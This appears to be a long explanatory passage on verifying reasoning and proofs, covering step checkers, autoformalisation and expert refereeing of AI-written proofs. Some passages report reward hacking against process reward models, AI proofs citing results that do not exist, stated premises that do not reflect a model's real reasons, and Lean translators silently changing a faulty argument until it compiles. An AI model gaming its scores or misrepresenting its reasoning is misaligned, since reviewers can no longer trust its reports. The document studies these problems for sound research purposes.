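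All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and other projects now use newer ones for the same task. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to find the minimal set of earlier steps behind each step, and builds a tree from them that a person can inspect. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, with nearly the same two conditions that Mukherjee and colleagues set. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) also asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 for every link. A premise that the step plainly applies gets 1, one that it only implies gets less, and the model drops any link below 0.3. The format is now in wider use, but these projects use the extracted links for other purposes, so they don't replace the PERL figures. Current models would very likely score higher than those figures.

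*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* also forbids the model from adding steps or facts that aren't in the solution. This keeps the links faithful to the text, but the list can't include a premise that the solution's author never wrote down.

### VeriCoT and the premises nobody wrote down

VeriCoT, Feng and colleagues' system, instead supplies the missing premises. It translates each written step into first-order logic, a formal language with variables, relations and words such as "every" and "not". The Z3 solver then tests whether the step follows from what the system has already accepted.

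In Charlie's case, the first step repeats the facts in the question. The second is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, which doesn't follow from his birth year without a premise connecting birth years with ages. The system prompts a language model, which supplies the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Z3 confirms that the step now follows. The third step, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from the document's higher age limit of 21. The conclusion then follows without any new premises.

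A step fails if it contradicts earlier statements, if the model can't find premises that support it, or if the system can't translate it. The difference between the first two can be subtle. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the premise sets only an upper limit of 18 on Charlie's age. They say the solver would find a contradiction if the second step put Charlie at 15 or younger, but those ages are within the limit, so the solver would find the step unsupported instead. To find a contradiction, it would need another premise that sets a lower limit on Charlie's age.

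Feng and colleagues ran the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three fields:

| Test | Passes without added premises | Passes with added premises | Right answers among those that pass | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, logic puzzles | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| LegalBench-SARA, tax law | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

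The first column shows how much ordinary reasoning leaves out. In tax law, almost none of the reasoning passes as written. VeriCoT rejects about 85% of the legal reasoning even with added premises, although 80% of the answers are right. After the model used the reported errors to revise its reasoning, the pass rate in tax law rose to 25.2%.

The accuracy of answers that pass the check measures only whether the final answers are right, so it doesn't show how often the approved steps were sound. In biomedicine, passing the check raised the chance of a right answer by only three percentage points.

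The solver checks only the formulas, not the original sentences. If the language model mistranslates a step or adds a false premise to make it follow, the formulas can pass the check without representing the original argument. Feng and colleagues acknowledge both problems and have a second model review the premises. It rated 84–93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, but only 77–81% necessary. A person can do the same review, because VeriCoT lists the premises in plain English. A false premise is much easier to notice in that list than when the author never stated it.

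*SymDiag* (2026) addresses mistranslation by translating each step twice into Prolog, a logic programming language. One version comes from the step as written and the other from a stricter restatement of it. If the two are incompatible, the system flags the translation as a possible cause, so the author doesn't get the blame for a bad formula. Two translations that share a mistake would still agree. (Translating steps into Lean runs into the same difficulty.)

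### VANESSA and the trouble with rewording

In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) came closer to measuring what a judge needs by labelling 5,194 steps by hand for validity and groundedness. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and grounded if every premise comes from the given text or an earlier conclusion.

In the opening example, faulty reasoning reaches the right answer. Every game in the Top List either won critical acclaim or sold a million copies. "Legend of Zelda" is in the list and didn't win acclaim, so it sold a million copies. The faulty reasoning instead invalidly concludes from the game's place in the list that it won acclaim. It then invents the premise that acclaimed games sell a million copies, and arrives at the same answer.

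Solutions often reach the right answer through invalid steps. In one set of solutions by Llama 2, a right answer was almost no evidence that the steps were valid. Overall, 51% of the steps were valid. When Sadeddine and Suchanek tried approving every step of each solution that had the right answer, 53% of the approved steps were valid.

Their own checker, VANESSA, splits sentences at words such as "and", "or" and "if", leaving the simple statements between them whole. A solver then applies rules of logic to those statements. To connect different wordings, such as "is in the Top List" and "made it into the Top List", VANESSA uses a language model to judge whether one simple statement implies another. In its fully symbolic mode, it uses no language model, and two statements match only if they are identical.

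In the next table, precision is the share of approved steps that were valid, and recall is the share of valid steps that VANESSA approved. The ranges cover different versions of each test.

| Steps from | Symbolic: precision | Symbolic: recall | With Llama 3: precision | With Llama 3: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, simple generated sentences | 91–100% | 99–100% | 89–99% | 93% |
| FOLIO, more natural and varied sentences | 94–97% | 16–26% | 74–81% | 60–69% |
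| EntailmentBank, science facts in varying words | 73–78% | 4% | 65–76% | 69–75% |

On FOLIO, a judge can nearly always trust the symbolic mode's approval of a step, but the mode approves only 26% of sound steps. At that recall, a sound three-step derivation would pass less than 2% of the time if the steps were independent. On EntailmentBank, even the approvals are unreliable. An author could raise the recall by repeating the exact wording of earlier claims, which takes little effort if a language model does the writing.

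Adding Llama 3 lets many more valid steps pass, but also more invalid ones. One invalid step concluded that Djokovic is a professional tennis player from the premises that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete. Llama 3 had classified the second premise as implying the conclusion, probably because it used outside information about Djokovic. The conclusion is true, but the step is invalid because the same reasoning would show that any swimmer is a professional tennis player.

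### Fixed questions in medicine

Some fields without a formal language have official checklists. Medical reviewers, for example, rate each trial's risk of bias before they combine the trials' results. For each type of bias, guidelines set out a series of questions, and a fixed decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, use these questions to train a model. Each step of its reasoning has to name a question and answer it. A program checks both against reference labels and gives further credit for the right final rating. Suppose each correctly named question is worth half a point, each correct answer another half, and the right final rating one point. A model that names all four questions, answers three correctly and gets the rating right scores 4.5 out of 5. A reward based only on the final rating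 would give this model the same score as one that guessed the rating correctly.

Pronesti and colleagues wanted to avoid using language models to judge steps, so they developed what they call a verifiable process reward model. Language-model judges can be unreliable. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that changing a few words in the judge's instructions could move its score by 3 to 4 points. Some judges tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. Agrawal (2026), in *VeriGate*, reports that when training directly maximises the scores of a process reward model, the trained model learns to score higher while its results under a reliable verifier stay flat.

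Model judges can still be useful alongside a check of the answer. *PRIME* (2026) compared rewards for right answers with rewards that also depended on a model's verdict on the reasoning. Adding the verdict raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion.

The fixed questions gave more mixed results. Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without rewards for the steps, and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall across the ratings. The step rewards raised F1 from 70.2 to 76.7 on one dataset, but only from 58.0 to 58.5 and from 45.1 to 47.2 on the other two.

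The word "verifiable" also overstates what the method does. The program compares the answer at each step with a reference answer that came from another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, with a human check afterwards. It compares only the labels, so if both models misread a trial's report and label the trial as randomized, the step gets full points.

A new trial has no reference answers, so a judge can check only whether the rating follows from the model's own answers under the decision tree. This check fully verifies the last step, but someone has to read the trial to check the earlier ones. With the list of questions, that person at least knows what to look for.

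### What if the list leaves out the real reason?

A model may write a list of premises that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. For example, it may have reproduced the remainder of 3^13 from its training data and added the repeated squaring afterwards.

If the judge only wants to know whether the claim is true, it doesn't matter how the model found it. The step passes if the listed premises are enough to establish the claim and fails if they aren't. Mathematicians often guess a result years before they can prove it, and nobody objects to the proof for that reason.

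The defence works only if the checker does not supply missing premises itself. In the Djokovic example, the checker supplied the missing fact from its own knowledge. The checker that accepted invented numbers in Ling and colleagues' test made a similar mistake. But a stricter checker will reject sound steps that rely on facts every specialist knows, and the author then has to add those facts as premises.

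A judge who wants to predict what the model will do next time needs to know the real reason for its choice. Suppose a model recommends a supplier and lists a low price and quick delivery, but chose it because the supplier's name came first. The listed premises may all be true and may even justify the choice, yet the model will recommend a worse supplier if that one comes first next time. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between whether a second model can get from the written reasoning to the answer and whether the reasoning influenced the answer. Rewarding right answers in training does not guarantee either. A judge can test for influence by changing a listed premise, such as the price, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

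Omitted premises are most dangerous in the fields where written claims are most useful. In mathematics, a conclusion that follows from three premises still follows if someone adds a fourth, but in medicine it may not. "The patient has a bacterial infection; amoxicillin treats it; so the patient should take amoxicillin" is reasonable. But if the patient is allergic to penicillin, the advice is dangerous even if both premises are true, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

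Authors can reduce this risk by listing the absence of an exception as a separate premise, such as "the patient's record shows no allergy to penicillin". The judge can then look it up like any other premise, but the author or the judge has to think of the exception first.

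## The case for reading the derivation as a whole

Critics of piecewise checking think that much of what makes a derivation convincing, or wrong, lies outside any single step. For example, a doctor can approve every listed premise of a prescription and still miss an allergy that nobody listed. The best-known version of the critics' argument concerns mathematical proof.

### Proof as a social process

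In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which attacked efforts to prove software correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, not because its proof is a chain of valid steps. An author explains the proof to colleagues, who look for holes. If it survives, referees and other readers go through it, restate it and use the theorem in their own work. If the theorem is false, one of those uses will probably lead to an absurd result.

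"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Reading the steps had not shown which result was wrong, but a third, separate proof later supported the American one.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs would never get this treatment, because such proofs are long and dull and nobody outside the project has a use for their lemmas.

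William Thurston, a Fields medallist, made a related argument in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the purpose of mathematics was human understanding, and that people are poor at checking formal correctness but quite good at sensing where a proof is weak. For example, if a proof that √2 is irrational works equally well for √4, which is 2, the reader knows that it contains an error before finding the faulty line.

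Thurston's concern has become more pressing now that AI systems produce proofs in large numbers. In an open letter in autumn 2026, 28 Fields medallists warned that AI labs risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the labs' recent papers as almost impenetrable to humans. Mathematicians are still trying to follow OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

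Defenders of formal proof reply that the social process also fails. Around 1990, Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in topology. In 1998, Carlos Simpson posted an argument that it was false, but Voevodsky believed the theorem until 2013. Voevodsky, who became a leading advocate of proof assistants, later wrote that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

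The defenders can also argue that dullness is a reason to use software, which can check the proofs that nobody wants to read. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees spent years on the proof and said only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a formal proof, which they finished in 2014.

The defenders have the better argument about whether a formal statement is true. But a 200-terabyte certificate doesn't give anyone the understanding that Thurston wanted. Most derivations also have no formal version, so the people judging them have to work with ordinary text.

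### What a single step leaves unsaid

A step in ordinary text can depend on at least five kinds of context that the author hasn't written into it:

| Kind of context | What the judge sees | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and defined terms | "It is therefore admissible." | What "it" refers to, and what "admissible" means |
| Standing assumptions | (A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B² | A remark ten pages earlier that all the matrices commute, so that AB = BA |
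| Scope of variables | m = 2k and n = 2k, so m + n = 4k | Whether k is the same number both times |
| Conventions of a field | log 8 = 3 | That the author is a computer scientist and uses base 2 |
| Standards of what counts as enough | "The other case is similar." | How much detail the author owes the reader |

A fault can pass a check of every step when a derivation uses one variable for two numbers. Suppose m and n are even. The author writes m = 2k for some whole number k and, on the next page, n = 2k for some whole number k. Each statement is correct on its own. Adding the equations gives m + n = 4k, which would make the sum of any two even numbers divisible by 4. That is false, since 2 + 4 = 6. A judge who sees the two equations as premises will accept the addition, because nothing in them shows that k was introduced twice.

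*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test in which experts refereed AI-written proofs. One AI system used the word "admissible" throughout a topology proof without defining it. The referees guessed that it meant a condition in the problem statement, and under that interpretation the proof was correct. A judge who saw only one step would have had nothing to base that guess on.

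Standards are harder to specify, because two careful judges can apply different ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* gives the rules for two tests. In an olympiad solution, a missing argument counts as a substantial error if it is nontrivial, even when the intended strategy is clear. In a research-level solution, the same gap is minor if the author states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has shown that the route fails.

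Whether an answer is complete enough also depends on what anyone knows how to prove. One of Abouzaid and colleagues' problems was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds for all weighted sums of independent yes-or-no events. The mathematicians who set it suspected that the inequality holds up to p = 1/3 but could prove it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One AI system found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality when p is 1/k, or 2/k with k at least 6. Most values below 1/3 remain undecided, so a judge who compared the answer with the question would have called it incomplete, but all three referees asked only for minor revisions.

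### Faults without a location

Some faults consist of something the author never wrote. Suppose an author claims that n² − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n, and gives two cases:

- If n = 3k, then n² − n = 3k(3k − 1), which is divisible by 3.
- If n = 3k + 1, then n² − n = (3k + 1)3k, which is divisible by 3.

Both lines are correct, but the claim is false, since n = 2 gives 2. The proof omits numbers of the form 3k + 2. A judge who checks the two cases separately finds no mistake in either.

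Judges can also report a missing case when nothing is missing. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with those in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid. For two propositions about square numbers, Heath also covers cubes, and the AI judge marked the other proofs down for leaving cubes out. Two experts rejected three of the 29 errors it reported because the propositions never mentioned cubes.

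A word can also change its meaning between steps. Take this argument about two drugs:

1. A trial found no significant difference between the drugs.
2. If there is no significant difference between two drugs, a pharmacist can swap them.
3. So a pharmacist can swap these two.

In the first claim, "significant" is a statistical term. If the trial had only twenty patients, it could easily have missed a large difference. The second claim is reasonable only if "significant" means "large enough to matter to a patient". A statistician checking the first claim and a doctor checking the second would both approve, and neither would notice that the word had changed meaning unless they discussed how they had read it.

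An author can also prove the wrong thing. On a geometry problem, one of the systems that Abouzaid and colleagues tested proved a weaker theorem than the one required. Another cited a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, attributed it to an earlier paper that contains no such result, and then deduced the answer in a few lines. The deduction is valid, but a reader of the whole solution would wonder why a research problem was so easy to solve.

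Reading one step at a time can also make sound work look wrong. To solve √x = x − 2, a student squares both sides and writes "the solutions are 1 and 4". That is false, because √1 is 1 and 1 − 2 is −1. But if the student tests both numbers on the next line and discards 1, any judge who isn't very literal would accept the solution.

Most of these faults can be located at a specific step if the author writes more down. If the author has to state that every whole number has the form 3k or 3k + 1, a judge can reject that sentence as false. Putting two definitions of "significant" side by side would expose the flaw in the argument about the drugs. But someone has to know which sentence is missing.

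### Rewriting claims to stand alone

Researchers who check facts in ordinary text have tried to supply the missing context automatically. In 2021, Choi and colleagues defined decontextualisation as rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text. "She won it again eight years later" might become "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911".

It isn't obvious how much context to add when rewriting a claim. Gunjal and Durrett argued in 2024 that a rewritten claim should contain enough to be unambiguous but as little else as possible. If a model writes "the French physicist Marie Curie" in a claim about her prize, a judge may reject the claim because she was born in Warsaw, even though her birthplace has nothing to do with the prize.

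Splitting a claim into smaller questions raises another problem, because a question can rest on a false assumption. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, use the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. A model might ask which Bollywood film won, or whether any did, but both questions assume there were Oscars that year, and the first ceremony was in 1929. The paper's method therefore asks whether there were Oscars in 1928 before it asks who won.

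They compared three ways of checking claims against evidence. In the first, a model reads the claim and the evidence and gives a verdict. In the second, it also gets questions that another prompt derived from the claim. In the third, the questions no longer contain presuppositions. BioNLI contains biomedical claims, and WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims.

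| Test | Instructions to the model | No questions | Plain questions | Presuppositions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI | SG1 | 72.3% | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| BioNLI | SG2 | 73.7% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| BioNLI | MiniCheck | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| WiCE | SG1 | 73.4% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| WiCE | SG2 | 76.4% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.7% | 81.7% | 82.3% |

Questions helped in every row, but removing their presuppositions added little, and on WiCE it lowered accuracy with two of the three sets of instructions. Better instructions helped about as much as the questions did. On both tests, the MiniCheck instructions without any questions beat the other two sets with plain questions.

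Roy Dipta and Ferraro also tried having a model answer each question separately before the final verdict, which is the version closest to checking a derivation piece by piece. This often lowered accuracy, and they suspect that wrong intermediate answers misled the final judge. In the version that worked, one model saw the claim, the evidence and all the questions together, so the questions were a checklist for a complete reading.

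Splitting can lose content too. About 11% of the smaller claims identified in WiCE had no question covering them. Roy Dipta and Ferraro add that Hu and colleagues (2025) got mixed results from splitting claims, depending on how strong the checking model was.

### How much text should a judge see?

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) treats this as two separate choices. One is the size of the piece the judge rules on, from a single equation to a paragraph. The other is how much earlier text the judge sees with it.

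The first test is ideal for checking in small pieces. Each problem is a triangle of numbers that starts with a row of four-digit numbers. Each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until one number is left. A triangle with eight starting numbers requires 28 additions. In about half of the triangles, a program changed one digit in one of the sums.

Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 49.5 when it read the whole triangle at once and 98.1 when it saw one addition at a time, with only the two numbers to add. (F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of sound derivations that the model accepts and the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error.) When reading the whole triangle, the model had instructions to check every equation, and its output looked as if it had done so. The two methods did about equally well when there were only two starting numbers, and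 so one addition.

For prose, Fang and colleagues had the judge assess one paragraph at a time while showing it all the earlier paragraphs. They used ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which people have marked the first error. The table gives results for ProcessBench's MATH set, which contains competition problems. PARC, described earlier, shows the judge only a step's premises.

| Model | What the judge sees | Sound solutions accepted | First error found | F1 |
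|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole solution at once | 63.8% | 23.7% | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One step with its premises (PARC) | 45.6% | 41.2% | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One paragraph with all earlier text | 80.7% | 41.7% | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole solution at once | 95.6% | 33.3% | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One step with its premises (PARC) | 86.9% | 53.9% | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One paragraph with all earlier text | 89.1% | 61.4% | 72.7 |

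These results are evidence against having a model read everything in one pass and give a verdict, but they also support the view that removing context does harm. The small model wrongly rejected more than half of the sound solutions when it saw only the premises, and fewer than a fifth when it saw all the earlier text.

The comparison has weaknesses. Fang and colleagues didn't have PARC's code, so they took PARC's figures from a public reply by its developers. The paragraph method also calls the model many times per solution, so some of its advantage over a single reading may come from extra computation. And it sometimes rejects more sound solutions than a complete reading does. With Llama 3.3 70B on olympiad problems, it accepted 64.6% of sound solutions, compared with 90.0% for a complete reading. All of these models are now old, and a current one would probably lose less by reading everything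 at once.

### First Proof

The First Proof project is the best evidence of how experts read AI-written research proofs. A group of mathematicians started it in February 2026 with ten questions from their own work whose proofs they had not published. *First Proof* (2026) explains that they focused on the most clearly specified stage of research, where the question and the framework are already settled.

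Anyone could try the questions for a week. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's ten proofs and six of Google DeepMind's seemed correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that OpenAI first thought its proof of the second problem was probably right, then changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

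For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three of them read each proof without knowing which system had written it. The editors' decisions on the 39 proofs were:

| Decision | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors or omissions that are easy to correct | 12 |
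| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the strategy | 19 |

So 17 of the 39 held up, and they covered seven of the ten problems.

The results improved in October. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and that ProofCouncil, which calls Astra and other models many times, solved nine. A system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. These counts include proofs with minor errors, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. In October, a blank answer scored zero and a wrong proof could score below zero, which penalised systems for wasting the referees' time.

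#### What was wrong with the proofs

The referees in the second batch repeatedly noticed that the AI systems handled routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest step, sometimes remarking that it followed from "standard arguments". One solution about matroids was clear until the crucial point, where the system wrote a vague paragraph and cited important works that were irrelevant to the claim. A judge who sampled steps at random would mostly have seen the good ones.

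Other proofs went wrong from the start. One system invented a definition of "proper proximality", the property it was supposed to establish, so the rest of its proof was about a different property. On two other problems, it tried to prove a false statement.

In the subtlest case, a proof involving a random process needed a property to hold from every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees this only from almost every one. Abouzaid and colleagues note in their summary of the reviews that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

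In the problem about probabilities, two systems relied on a lemma that supposedly came from the literature. The referees noted that a slightly weaker form of one system's version would settle a case of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. An expert who knows this would immediately suspect the lemma, but a judge who sees only the lemma and its citation has no reason to doubt it.

Yet many of these flaws are in a specific place in the proof. The random-process error is in one citation, and a judge who had the exact wording of the cited result could find it without reading anything else. The referees produced a counterexample to one version of the probability lemma, and anyone can check that counterexample on its own. Reading the whole proof was most useful for deciding which step to check so closely.

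#### Why checking was hard

AI systems make different mistakes from people, so referees can't rely on their usual sense of where to look for errors. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the reaction was "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" The mathematician Daniel Litt told the magazine that models overstate cited results and bury crucial errors in tedious calculations.

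Correct proofs could also be hard to check. One referee rated a proof in lattice theory essentially flawless but found it difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated. None of the solutions to the geometry problem about paper Möbius bands included a diagram, though readers in that subject need them. A referee estimated that an expert would take between two days and a week to rewrite one of the proofs that needed major revisions.

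The exposition was still weak in October. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but about a third got negative average scores for exposition.

#### How often do experts agree?

To turn the second batch into a test for automatic checkers, Barkallah and colleagues left out one system, whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct.

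Some of the disagreements were mild, with referees differing over how serious a problem was rather than where it was. One referee called a proof in computability theory essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions. In another case, the referees debated whether a gap called for rejection or major revisions, because they thought the missing fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

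Experts also sometimes disagree or are unsure about individual steps. Those who labelled the Who&When agent logs were unsure about some of their choices. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues (2024) began with three experts per solution and added up to two more if those three disagreed about the first error. They discarded a solution if no three experts gave the same answer. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the solutions that people find hardest to judge, so a model's score may overstate its ability.

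Referees agree less when the boundaries between categories are vague, and clearer instructions can help. When First Proof's referees asked what still counted as a minor revision, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the same area fixing the gap. The revision was minor if the referee would trust the correction without seeing it.

### What authors can write into the state

Authors can write down definitions, standing assumptions and the scope of each variable, and software can enforce all three. In Lean, the two numbers called k would be different variables, and the proof that m + n = 4k would fail. Authors can also replace pronouns with names, state that their cases cover every possibility, and put the original question beside the conclusion. This makes the text longer, but a language model can do much of the writing.

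Conventions are harder to write down because specialists stop noticing them. Sun's step-by-step checker failed because the derivation didn't state that a certain group was linear, which would have taken one line to add. Someone from outside the field may be better at finding such gaps than another specialist.

The state can include only part of the standard for what counts as enough. A novice can read the editors' rule about trusting a correction but can't apply it without knowing what a mathematician in that area could fix.

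Some evidence can't go into the state. When a proof is new, nobody has used its theorem, so the confidence from use that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described doesn't exist yet. An author who doesn't know that a lemma would settle an open conjecture can't say so. The test of replacing √2 with √4 applies to the whole argument, so a judge who has only one step can't run it.

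## Does the formal version check the argument that was written?

When an AI company publishes a paper with a Lean proof, a language model has usually produced the proof by translating the paper, a process called autoformalisation. The model may change the argument in translation, so the argument Lean checks may not be the one in the paper, though many readers treat the Lean proof as a check on the paper.

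A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a faithful translation of the theorem, one that says the same as the original, and any valid formal proof of it. To find out whether the written argument is sound, the reader also needs a faithful translation of every definition, lemma and step. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates these two aims and argues that people often mistake success at the first for success at the second.

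### A wrong factorisation comes back as a correct proof

Their simplest example is the theorem that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. According to the written proof, −1 is a double root and 1 is a single root, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and neither factor is negative.

The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the factorisation gives −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

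Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean, with code that compiles. The model found the right roots and returned a valid proof. A proof of that kind can be very short:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
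```

A faithful translation would have had `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` in the second line, and Lean would have rejected it. Someone who checks only whether the code compiles will conclude that the written proof passed.

The translator can also replace a correct argument with a different one. In another example, the theorem states that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when A is a symmetric matrix. The written proof changes to a basis in which the matrix is diagonal and gets the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof skips the change of basis and adds up the squares of the entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the first method gives 9 + 1 = 10 and the second gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both proofs are right, but the Lean proof would still have compiled if the author had made a mistake in the diagonalisation.

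Bastounis and colleagues trace this to the way such systems work:

1. The system starts with a faithful Lean version of the theorem and a written proof.
2. The model drafts a Lean proof, using the written one as a guide.
3. Lean checks the draft. If there is an error, the model revises the draft and tries again.
4. The loop ends with the first draft that Lean accepts.

No stage of this loop compares the accepted draft with the written proof. If the written proof contains a real error, a faithful translation won't compile, so the loop can end only after the model has departed from the text. The pressure to change the argument is therefore strongest when the argument is wrong, which is when a judge needs to know about the change.

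The same thing could happen with 3^13 mod 7. One of the faulty derivations described earlier passed through the wrong state (3, 1, 3) and still reached the right remainder, 3. A translator could "formalise" it as `3 ^ 13 % 7 = 3` with the proof `by decide`, which uses none of the states the author wrote.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force.

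OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found the proof. Separate groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and that they can blow up. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

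The accompanying repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains two main theorems about this problem. One concerns a fluid that fills all of space, and the other a fluid whose motion repeats periodically. In both cases, for any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for ever. (In the first case, the theorem rules out only solutions whose energy stays bounded.)

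The Lean proof influenced how people received the result. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, was struck that the Lean proof appeared at the same time as the written one, because writing formal proofs had been extremely tedious until very recently. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the Lean proof as the most important part of the release because anyone can check it by machine without having to trust OpenAI about the mathematics.

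This is a reasonable judgement about the theorem, provided that the formal statement is right and the kernel and axioms are sound, but it doesn't extend to the paper's lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues compared two passages of the paper with the closest Lean code and found that neither matched.

#### Four derivatives or five

The first mismatch is in Lemma 8.6. For a function F that repeats in two directions, the lemma bounds the function whose slope along a fixed direction is F, along with that function's first m derivatives. The paper assumes bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version assumes bounds on m + 5, so it proves a weaker result.

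Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. Each bounded derivative of F adds a factor of 1/r to the bound on the wave of frequency r. Taking m derivatives of the answer removes m of those factors, and recovering a function from its slope removes one more. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, three factors remain, so the wave contributes at most a constant times 1/r³.

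In two dimensions, roughly 2πr waves have a frequency near r. With three powers of r left in the denominator, their combined contribution is about 2πr/r³ = 2π/r², and the sum over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on is finite. With only two powers left, the contribution would be about 2π/r, and the sum would be infinite. So three powers are enough, but the Lean proof relies on a general lemma that uses four, and has to start from m + 5.

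This calculation supports the paper's version, so the mismatch is no reason to doubt Lemma 8.6. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in another problem is relying on a few lines of the paper that Lean hasn't checked.

#### A different bound with a different proof

The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The proof subtracts one from the other and shows that the difference, w, is zero. It must also bound the effect of the pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius R. In the bounds below, A measures how steeply w changes inside the ball, B measures how large w is there, and C is a constant.

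| Version | Bound on the pressure term |
|---|---|
| Paper | C/R × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)] |

The last terms agree, since 1/R times R^(−3/4) is R^(−7/4). But the Lean bound also depends on A, and the paper's doesn't. The paper has an inequality that bounds B in terms of A, but removing A from the Lean bound would require a bound on A in terms of B.

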